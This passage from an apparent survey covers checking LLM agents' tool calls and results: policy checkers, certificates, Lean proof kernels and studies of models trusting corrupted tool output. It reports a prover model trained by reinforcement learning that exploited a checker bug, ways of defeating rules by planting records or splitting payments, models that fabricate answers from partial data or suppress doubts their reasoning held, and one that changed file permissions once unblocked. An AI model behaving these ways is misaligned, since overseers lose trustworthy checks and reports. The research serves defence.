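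*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a successor to CaMeL whose interpreter is formally verified, and reports that some realistic tasks still require developers to relax the defence. Developers must state each exception explicitly in the system's programming language, so reviewers can at least find the exceptions.

### Trusted inputs and permitted sequences

LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the database snapshot is accurate and every call with consequences goes through the check. Both conditions are part of its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The proof also doesn't cover the written policy, so if a rule is mistranslated, the check applies the mistranslated version. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their τ²-bench policies and then corrected them by hand. They also used a model to simulate the customer's confirmation screen,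 and it sometimes recorded approvals that did not match what the customer had agreed to.

An attacker may be able to write to the records that a rule relies on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule that looked for a payee's origin in earlier records. One planted line defeated the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it prevented this without reducing detection or raising more false alarms.

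Harm can also come from a series of calls that are each allowed. The bank contract above permits two approved transfers of 1,000, so a payment of 2,000 can get past the limit in two halves. A rule that uses the history can stop this:

(this transfer) + (total sent to the same payee in the past 24 hours) ≤ 1,000

But the rule does not cover payments split between two payees or spread over two days. Developers have to anticipate each pattern, and broader rules catch more legitimate payments.

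Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through five general rules, each of which required an earlier approval or confirmation for one kind of risky action. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks built from calls that each looked harmless. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, including 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. The AgentDojo records contained no approvals, so the rules could not distinguish an approved transfer from an unapproved one. A live system that records approvals should do better, but the replay did not measure how much better.

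*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that checks made during a run gave guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. It rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty, usually because the claim rested on one or two narrow studies.

### What strict rules cost

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) argue that blocking non-compliant calls does little to help models complete tasks correctly and within the rules. They tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks. In retail, a checker intercepted 94.1% of one model's non-compliant calls, yet in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The planning and checking steps also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

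These results are weak evidence against deterministic checks. The checker was a language model, which accounts for much of the added cost. The same models completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely without any checker, so checking did not cause the low scores. The study does show that a model may be unable to find a permitted alternative after a call is blocked. LeanGuard's feedback helped only modestly. With the feedback, models later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of blocked actions, compared with 5.5% when they learned only that the call had not run.

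Another remedy is to let a person approve calls that the rules would otherwise block. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated such approvals with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo and still found that usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points. Real approvals would also take people's time.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a deterministic check combined with a sandbox reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%. The system denied 20.4% of legitimate requests, or 11.1% after case-by-case review. The deterministic check used no tokens, while the hosted language models it was compared with cost an average of $0.22 per decision. This saving applies only to rules that a program can decide from the call and the records. A person or another model must still decide whether a message is abusive or a diagnosis is honest.

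## Checking that a tool's result is correct

A tool call that these rules allow can still return a wrong result. The tool may have a bug or stop partway through, and a company that runs it for others may skip some of the work. Repeating the computation would expose some of these faults, but for many problems, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it.

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 in front of an audience. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it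 by looking up 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

### Answers that come with a certificate

In 2011, Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed *certifying algorithms*, which return a certificate with every answer. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it correct for that input. For example, the two factors that Cole found for 2^67 − 1 are a certificate that the number is composite.

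A certificate can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a tool returns 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of that equation, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

A SAT solver needs a different certificate for each of its two answers. Take the formula

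(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

If the solver answers "satisfiable", its certificate is an assignment, here a and b both true, and the checker substitutes the values. With a fourth condition, (not a or not b), no assignment works. The solver can prove this by logging a *refutation*:

1. The conditions (a or b) and (not a or b) together require b to be true, whichever value a has.
2. The conditions (a or not b) and (not a or not b) together require b to be false.
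3. These two conclusions contradict each other.

Every step applies the same rule, so a very short program can check the log, but the log can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a refutation of about 200 terabytes.

Finding a satisfying assignment has recently become easier, at least in theory. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that solves SAT problems with conditions of fixed length faster than a widely used conjecture allowed. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables, while checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula.

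A language model could have guessed the assignment, and the check would be just as strong, though only for the formula as written.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some checks work without a certificate if the user accepts a tiny chance of error. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described one for matrix multiplication, an operation that takes up much of the time in scientific computing. Suppose a tool claims that A × B = C, where

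```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50. Instead of multiplying A by B, the checker picks a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random. It computes B × r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. If C is correct, the two sides always match. Here they match for two of the four possible vectors:

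| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong in row i and column j, changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the gap between the two sides in row i by exactly the size of that error. The gap can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the error. Twenty rounds with fresh vectors reduce the chance of missing it to at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

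For n-by-n matrices, each round of checking takes on the order of n² steps. When n is 1,000, the method taught in school needs a billion multiplications to compute the product, while twenty rounds of checking need 20 million.

Faster multiplication methods cannot remove this advantage for very large matrices. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 steps. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI then proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The guaranteed saving is modest, since twenty rounds of checking fall below that minimum only when n exceeds 2.56 million. Twenty rounds need fewer multiplications than the school method once n exceeds 20.

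The checker must pick r after the tool has returned C. If the tool had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could return any numbers in the second column of C and still pass the check. The test therefore gives much less assurance when a model writes both the answer and the test than when a harness draws its own random numbers. Rounding can also make the two sides of the check differ slightly even when the product is correct, and a tolerance for such differences can hide small errors.

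The same idea works for algebra. The faulty proof that Bastounis and colleagues gave to GPT-6 Astra factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 2, the first expression equals 3 and the second equals 9, so the factorisation is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at three points at most. If a checker draws x at random from a million whole numbers, a wrong factorisation passes with probability at most three in a million.

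### How a small kernel checks a large proof

In a proof assistant, the proof itself is the certificate. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof then takes four steps:

1. A person or model writes the proof, often using *tactics*, which are small programs that fill in routine details.
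2. A component called the elaborator runs the tactics and produces a *proof term*, in which every step is explicit.
3. The *kernel*, a small separate program, checks each step of the term against a fixed list of rules. Where the term applies a proof of "if P then Q" to some object, the kernel confirms that the object really is a proof of P.
4. The kernel accepts the theorem if the whole term has the type given by the theorem's statement.

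The model, the tactics and the elaborator can all be faulty without making a false theorem pass. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's elaborator is untrusted by design, because an attacker could bypass it and write the compiled files directly.

Several things remain in the trusted base:

- the kernel's own code
- the compiler, runtime and hardware that run the kernel
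- the rules and axioms of Lean's logic, which must not contradict each other
- the software that shows the user the statement and the verdict
- the statement and the definitions it uses.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, shows how some of these can fail. Of seven small Lean files that all build successfully, one proves what it appears to prove, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Three of the six misleading files alter a definition or type. They pass every kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the change. Two rely on an added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, and both appear in Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem. The last skips the kernel during the build, so only a later re-check rejects it.

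The list of axioms also needs interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists three. The theorem had not changed, but Lean's library now proved it differently. All three axioms are standard, so a well-designed checker would accept either list and reject only lists that include an axiom outside the standard set.

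### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both functions add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large matrix quickly.

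Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, implies that the permanent has no such shortcut. VP is the class of polynomials that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger-looking class that contains the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

on the number of operations needed for the permanent of an n × n matrix. Here Ω means "at least some constant times". This grows faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Neither proof settles P versus NP, which concerns a more powerful kind of computation.

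Both companies published Lean versions. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines in 324 files and accompanies a 70-page paper, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had reviewed it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers such a check a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand.

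Mathematicians still have to understand the argument and review the final statement. Having two releases helps with that review, because if one company had defined the permanent or a circuit carelessly, the other would probably not have made the same mistake. But both Lean proofs depend on the same logic and kernel, so their agreement is no evidence against a bug there.

Checking a proof of this size takes little compute. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The largest AI-written proofs are harder to check. Kevin Buzzard recounts in the Xena post that the computer ran out of memory while trying to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then gave Buzzard access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some Lean users are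 proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which de Moura warns are too large for the current way of re-checking proofs with separate kernels.

### Flaws in the checkers

If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, it also rewards proofs that Lean accepts by mistake. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning in 2025. A small version of the model appeared to solve some competition problems that a much larger version could not. Some of its proofs exploited a bug that kept the software around Lean's kernel from reporting that they were incomplete.

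In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

The disproof was false. De Moura explains that Lean's kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested definitions without checking them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any other statement follows. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug. Nanoda did check the parameters that the kernel dropped, but Kumar used a week-old copy with an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. That copy happened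 to accept the invalid expression. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

The case shows why independent checkers protect less against a deliberate search for their bugs than against accidental errors. If two checkers each miss 1% of faulty proofs independently, one faulty proof in 10,000 gets past both. But a model that knows about a bug in each can look for a proof that exploits both bugs. Checkers may also share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

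Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checking is worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. In his preferred design, only the kernel, a small protected part of the program, can create theorems, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. This saves a lot of memory but leaves no complete proof for another program to check.

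Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Researchers found these bugs by looking for them, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem. Even so, the result is a good reason to store proofs that come from a model nobody fully trusts.

Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of the theorem with a mark showing it had passed. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

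Lean's developers have since added four more kernels and a command that re-checks a project with all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche but not in the compiler or runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. An attacker could exploit this only if a bug in the official kernel had hidden a real mistake in con-leche, and would then have to find a false theorem that both kernels accept.

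In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people used the new kernel on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon after its release. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unasked, apart from publicity stunts made to look that way. The DeepSeek case is compatible with this if the model never set out to find a bug, since reinforcement learning can make an exploit more common after the model finds it once by chance.

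### Results without a short certificate

There is often no shortcut for checking a simulation. In the earlier example of a loan with interest added and rounded every day for 30 years, a tool could save the balance after each of the 10,950 days, and a checker could recompute 100 randomly chosen days, each from the previous day's saved balance. If the tool got 5% of the days wrong, the checker would find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If it got one day wrong, the probability would be 0.9%, even though that mistake affects every later balance. Freivalds' check is much more likely to catch a single error because each round uses every entry of the matrix.

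Some statistical results have a certificate. For example, least-squares linear regression finds the line or plane that best fits the data. The fit is optimal exactly when, for every predictor, multiplying each leftover error by the predictor's value and adding up the products gives zero. A checker can test this condition faster than it can redo the fit. The test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether a linear model suits the data.

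Results based on random sampling are harder to check. Suppose a tool simulates 10,000 borrowers and estimates that 50% will default. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so a correct second run with new random numbers could easily give 51%. A checker comparing the two runs has to tolerate differences of this size, so it would miss a bug with a similarly small effect. If the tool saves its *seed*, the number that determines its random choices, a second run with the same seed should match exactly. But a model might have tried fifty seeds and reported the most favourable result, so the checker should also run the tool with a new seed.

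A saved page can show what a search found, but a checker can confirm that a search found nothing only by searching everything again. Developers can organise a database so that a checker can confirm an entry is absent without a full search. In an alphabetical fraud list, for example, two neighbouring entries prove that no name between them is on the list, as long as the checker can reliably confirm that they are neighbours.

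### What each kind of check costs and establishes

When a problem has no certificate, a user can run the tool again, compare its result with another program's, test the tool on other inputs, or ask for a cryptographic proof of execution.

| Check | Cost | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same program again | About the same as the first run | The program gives this result repeatably | Any bug in the program |
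| Run an independent implementation | A second run, plus writing the second program | Two programs agree | Mistakes that both programs share |
| Test the tool on other inputs | One run for each test | The tool passes on those inputs | Errors on different inputs |
| Check a cryptographic proof of execution | Very high to produce, very low to check | A stated program produced this output from a stated input | Any bug in the program |

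If the model used the yearly formula for the original five-year loan, rerunning its code would return 13,382.26 every time. A second program would expose the mistake only if its author read the question correctly. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They compared 27 versions written from the same specification and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

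Chiatti and colleagues describe running code, compiling it and testing its parts as empirical checks that filter out invalid results. Poorly chosen tests can miss errors. For example, a loan calculator tested only with zero interest can pass even if its formula is wrong. Random tests make it possible to estimate an upper limit on how often a program fails. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, so passing all 300 suggests that the failure rate is below 1%. This holds only if real inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that don't.

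A cryptographic proof of execution is for a user who can't repeat the run, perhaps because the provider's data is private or the computation is too large. One common design works like this:

1. The provider runs the program and records the state of the computation after each step.
2. Software encodes the record as polynomials, in such a way that the record is valid only if certain equations between them hold. A single wrong step makes an equation fail at almost every point.
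3. The provider publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the encoding, which prevents it from changing the record afterwards.
4. The fingerprint determines some unpredictable points, and the provider reveals the polynomials' values there.
5. The user's checker confirms that the values match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations.

The encoding solves the problem with the daily loan balances, where a few random samples would probably miss one bad step. Producing the proof has typically taken at least thousands of times as much computing as the original run, but checking it can take milliseconds. The method also relies on cryptographic assumptions that a new algorithm could break.

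A cryptographic proof of this kind could let someone with a laptop confirm that a Lean kernel had accepted a 13-million-line proof, without needing a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The overhead probably makes this impractical today. The cryptographic proof would also show only that the kernel had accepted the Lean proof, and the kernel could be wrong. If the provider had run the July 2026 version of the kernel on the Collatz disproof, the user would have received a valid cryptographic proof that the kernel had accepted a false theorem.

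## How models treat wrong tool results

Certificates and independent programs can expose many wrong results, but most tool calls get no such check. The model reads the result and writes an answer. Often it could also have answered without the tool, and when its own answer differs from the tool's result, it has to choose between them.

The right choice depends on which source is more reliable. Suppose the model alone is right with probability m, the tool is right with probability t, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the tool is

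t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

Suppose a model and a tool make errors independently, and they disagree on a question that one of them got right. The tool is more likely to be right exactly when its accuracy, t, is higher than the model's, m. If a model gets 85% of sums right and a calculator gets 99.9% right, the calculator is right in about 99.4% of such disagreements, so doubting it would be a mistake. But if the model gets 95% of some set of historical questions right and search results are right only 70% of the time, the search results are right in only about 11% of such disagreements. A model that always trusted them would discard many correct answers.

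A model rarely has good estimates of m and t, but the result itself can be evidence of an error. If a calculator returns a negative number for the sum of two positive numbers, the result is wrong, however reliable the calculator usually is.

### How often models adopt wrong results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered the results before the models read them:

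- With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- With a sub-agent, the models summarised papers and novels. The sub-agent's report on each document contained one false headline claim, for example that the Transformer (the network design behind most language models) uses convolution instead of attention.
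- With a code executor, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The harness changed every number o that the code printed into a different number o′.

The formula for the code executor was

```
o′ = s × o × r    if d = +1
o′ = s × o ÷ r    if d = −1
where r = 1 + p/100
```

Here p sets the size of the error, d determines whether the number grows or shrinks, and s is +1 or −1, which keeps or reverses the sign. For plausible errors, p was a random number between 1 and 100. One problem asked for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With p = 20, the model would receive 8.456, 5.872 or the negative of one of these.

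The *adoption rate* is how often a model repeats the corrupted content in its final answer. A high rate can be reasonable if the model didn't know the answer, so the researchers also measured the *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
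|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the tool but had an override rate of 60.2% with it. Muse Glimmer 30B had an override rate of 4.7% on arithmetic but 59.1% on search. No model resisted wrong results from all three tools.

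Models still adopted some less plausible wrong results, including 24.5% of arithmetic results with much larger errors and 12.6% of search answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. They adopted 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers.

The models adopted wrong results less often when the errors were easier to spot. On arithmetic problems they could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of wrong results that kept the right sign and 15.5% of those that reversed it. They also adopted 13.0% of wrong sums, compared with 57.1% of wrong logarithms, which are harder to check mentally. In search, however, the override rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

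Yang and colleagues also tested four larger models on 90 of the search questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These figures are rough because the test ran each question only once. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

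Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In 54 tasks, six of the smaller models had to find a literary fact, look up a matching value in a table and do a calculation with it. When both tools worked, the models answered more than 98% correctly. When both returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with search and a code executor.

The rates were highest on questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read. Models adopted 94.7% of false claims on these questions, and the override rate was 91.9%. That override rate is weak evidence of overreliance. The questions had four options and the models got 40% right without the document, so many of their "correct" answers were probably guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess in favour of a report.

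### Right answers in the reasoning, wrong answers in the reply

Some models adopted a wrong tool result even though their reasoning contained the right answer. Yang and colleagues studied two Qwen models that expose their full chain of thought, and searched it for signs of doubt in the arithmetic runs where the model adopted a wrong result. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 6.9% of the runs.

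GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts about a tool's result. Few of the GPT summaries mentioned a conflict. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted wrong search or arithmetic results contained a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search runs, the figure was 1.5%.

A simple classifier could also tell from a model's activations whether it had accepted a correct or a wrong arithmetic result, with an AUC of at least 0.993 in each of the three models tested. The activations therefore contained information that something was wrong, but this information often did not change the answer.

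Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same number in the prompt. The instructions may explain part of this gap, since the code executor prompt told models to use the tool to solve the problem. Models adopted wrong search results and sub-agent reports about as often when the user supplied them as when they came from the tool.

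### Wrong results that keep coming

If a tool is wrong often enough, a model may do better without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompt, tools and number of steps the same and changing only what the tools returned. The tools gave correct evidence, no evidence, or misleading evidence on every call.

| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
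|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing several articles | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, the same kind of question | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows show F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers. In every row, the model scored lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence.

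Some of this loss comes from running out of steps rather than from believing false information. GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average when the search results were misleading, so it was often still searching when it reached the limit. The models tested are older, and the calculator test had only 100 problems.

A single wrong result did much less damage. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its 22.3 with no evidence. Runs in which the model expressed more uncertainty after the first search were more likely to fail.

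Whether a model recovers from a wrong tool result depends on what its next calls return. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) examined this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which the tables stay correct and only the tool's output changes. In one example, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool attributes it to Store A. A model could catch this mistake by reading the table, but not by checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable amount.

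A GPT model running in three different harnesses completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks with correct results. Altered results lowered this by 26 to 39 percentage points. Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at each task. Altering only the first relevant result produced these success rates:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second attempt from scratch | 100% |
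| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same check, with a list of things to look for | 97% |

Starting again worked at least as well as an explicit check because the tool had returned to normal by then. In a controlled version with 24 tasks, each tried twice, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded when the new evidence was correct, and none did when it was wrong.

The researchers also ran tests in which later results could be wrong too. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the model checked the result and still adopted the error. In 78 of these, every check returned altered evidence, so most of the 101 cases show the limits of rechecking with the same faulty tool rather than models ignoring a clear correction. However, *RITE* (2026) describes an online shopping agent that did ignore a correction. It fetched the correct data on its second try and then overwrote it while reasoning.

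### Missing data

Models handle explicit errors better than wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on tasks where one tool call went wrong. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the researcher had not introduced one, so some of the 58.8% were probably not responses to the wrong value.

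*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used more realistic faults. The models worked with real files and databases and a local web server, while the harness introduced faults such as timeouts, locked databases and incomplete results. Each of the 2,100 runs with faults ended in a correct answer, an honest failure (the model reported that it could not get the data, or gave no result) or a "fabrication", meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

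| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude recovered from wrong tool results almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high recovery rate does not necessarily mean a low fabrication rate.

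The type of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% ended in fabrication. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the model reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, because the model added real figures correctly but treated them as the complete data.

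Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the model repeated the faulty call at most once. Models that retried a visibly failing call three or more times made things up in only 7.0% of runs, contrary to the common guess that fabrication follows many failed attempts.

A model can also overstep its authority when it recovers from an error. The harness normally stopped models from changing file permissions. When the researchers removed this block, DeepSeek's success rate on tasks with a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers counted these successes as recoveries, but the owner of a real file may have restricted it on purpose.

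The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues removed the chain of thought, and the Qwen models with reasoning adopted fewer plausible wrong results than those without. But Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning. This may be because Kraishan measured reporting by what a model wrote after the faulty result, and a reasoning model may consider a problem without mentioning it there.

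### Remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy: extra instructions, reliability labels on search results, further training, and changes to the network's activations. The table shows how often models adopted wrong results, and their accuracy when results were correct, before and after each remedy.

| Remedy | Tool | Adoption rate | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to compare the result with prior knowledge | Search | 75.4% → 67.6% | 94.2% → 90.9% |
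| | Sub-agent | 39.0% → 29.3% | 68.1% → 63.7% |
| | Code | 40.2% → 31.2% | 99.8% → 100.0% |
| Instruction to verify conflicts in a different way | Search | 75.4% → 70.0% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| | Sub-agent | 39.0% → 35.2% | 68.1% → 69.9% |
| | Code | 40.2% → 30.4% | 99.8% → 99.9% |
| "Low" reliability label | Search | 75.4% → 70.3% | Not measured |
| Training on preferred answers, Qwen3-30B | Search | 83.1% → 78.4% | 92.8% → 91.1% |
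| Reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B | Search | 68.8% → 71.3% | 94.5% → 94.7% |
| Steering, Qwen3-30B | Code | 58% → 45% | 100% → 100% |

The instruction to verify gave the best balance, but models still adopted 70% of wrong search results. A third instruction, to disclose conflicts to the user, barely changed how often models adopted sub-agent reports or arithmetic results.

Reliability labels had a small effect. Models adopted 74.9% of wrong results labelled "High" and 70.3% of those labelled "Low". Someone also has to assign the labels, and a provider that could reliably identify false results could remove those results instead of labelling them.

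Training models to resist wrong tool results worked poorly. The "preferred answers" method trained models on pairs of responses to the same wrong result, favouring the one that resisted it. This lowered the rate at which all three models adopted wrong results, but by less than 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers lowered the rate in one model and raised it slightly in the other two. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful examples, including some that resisted wrong results, raised its adoption rate to 78.6% and lowered its accuracy with correct results to 85.6%. Each method used only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger training runs might do better.

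*Steering* adds a fixed direction to a network's activations, here the average difference between its activations when reading wrong results and when reading correct ones. At low strength, steering raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy when the tool returned wrong results from 23% to 29%. The same strength reduced the share of wrong results that Gemma-4-31B adopted only from 28% to 25%, and its accuracy when the tool returned wrong results fell from 17% to 7%. At high strength, Qwen adopted 3% of wrong results but answered only 10% of problems correctly when the tool worked.

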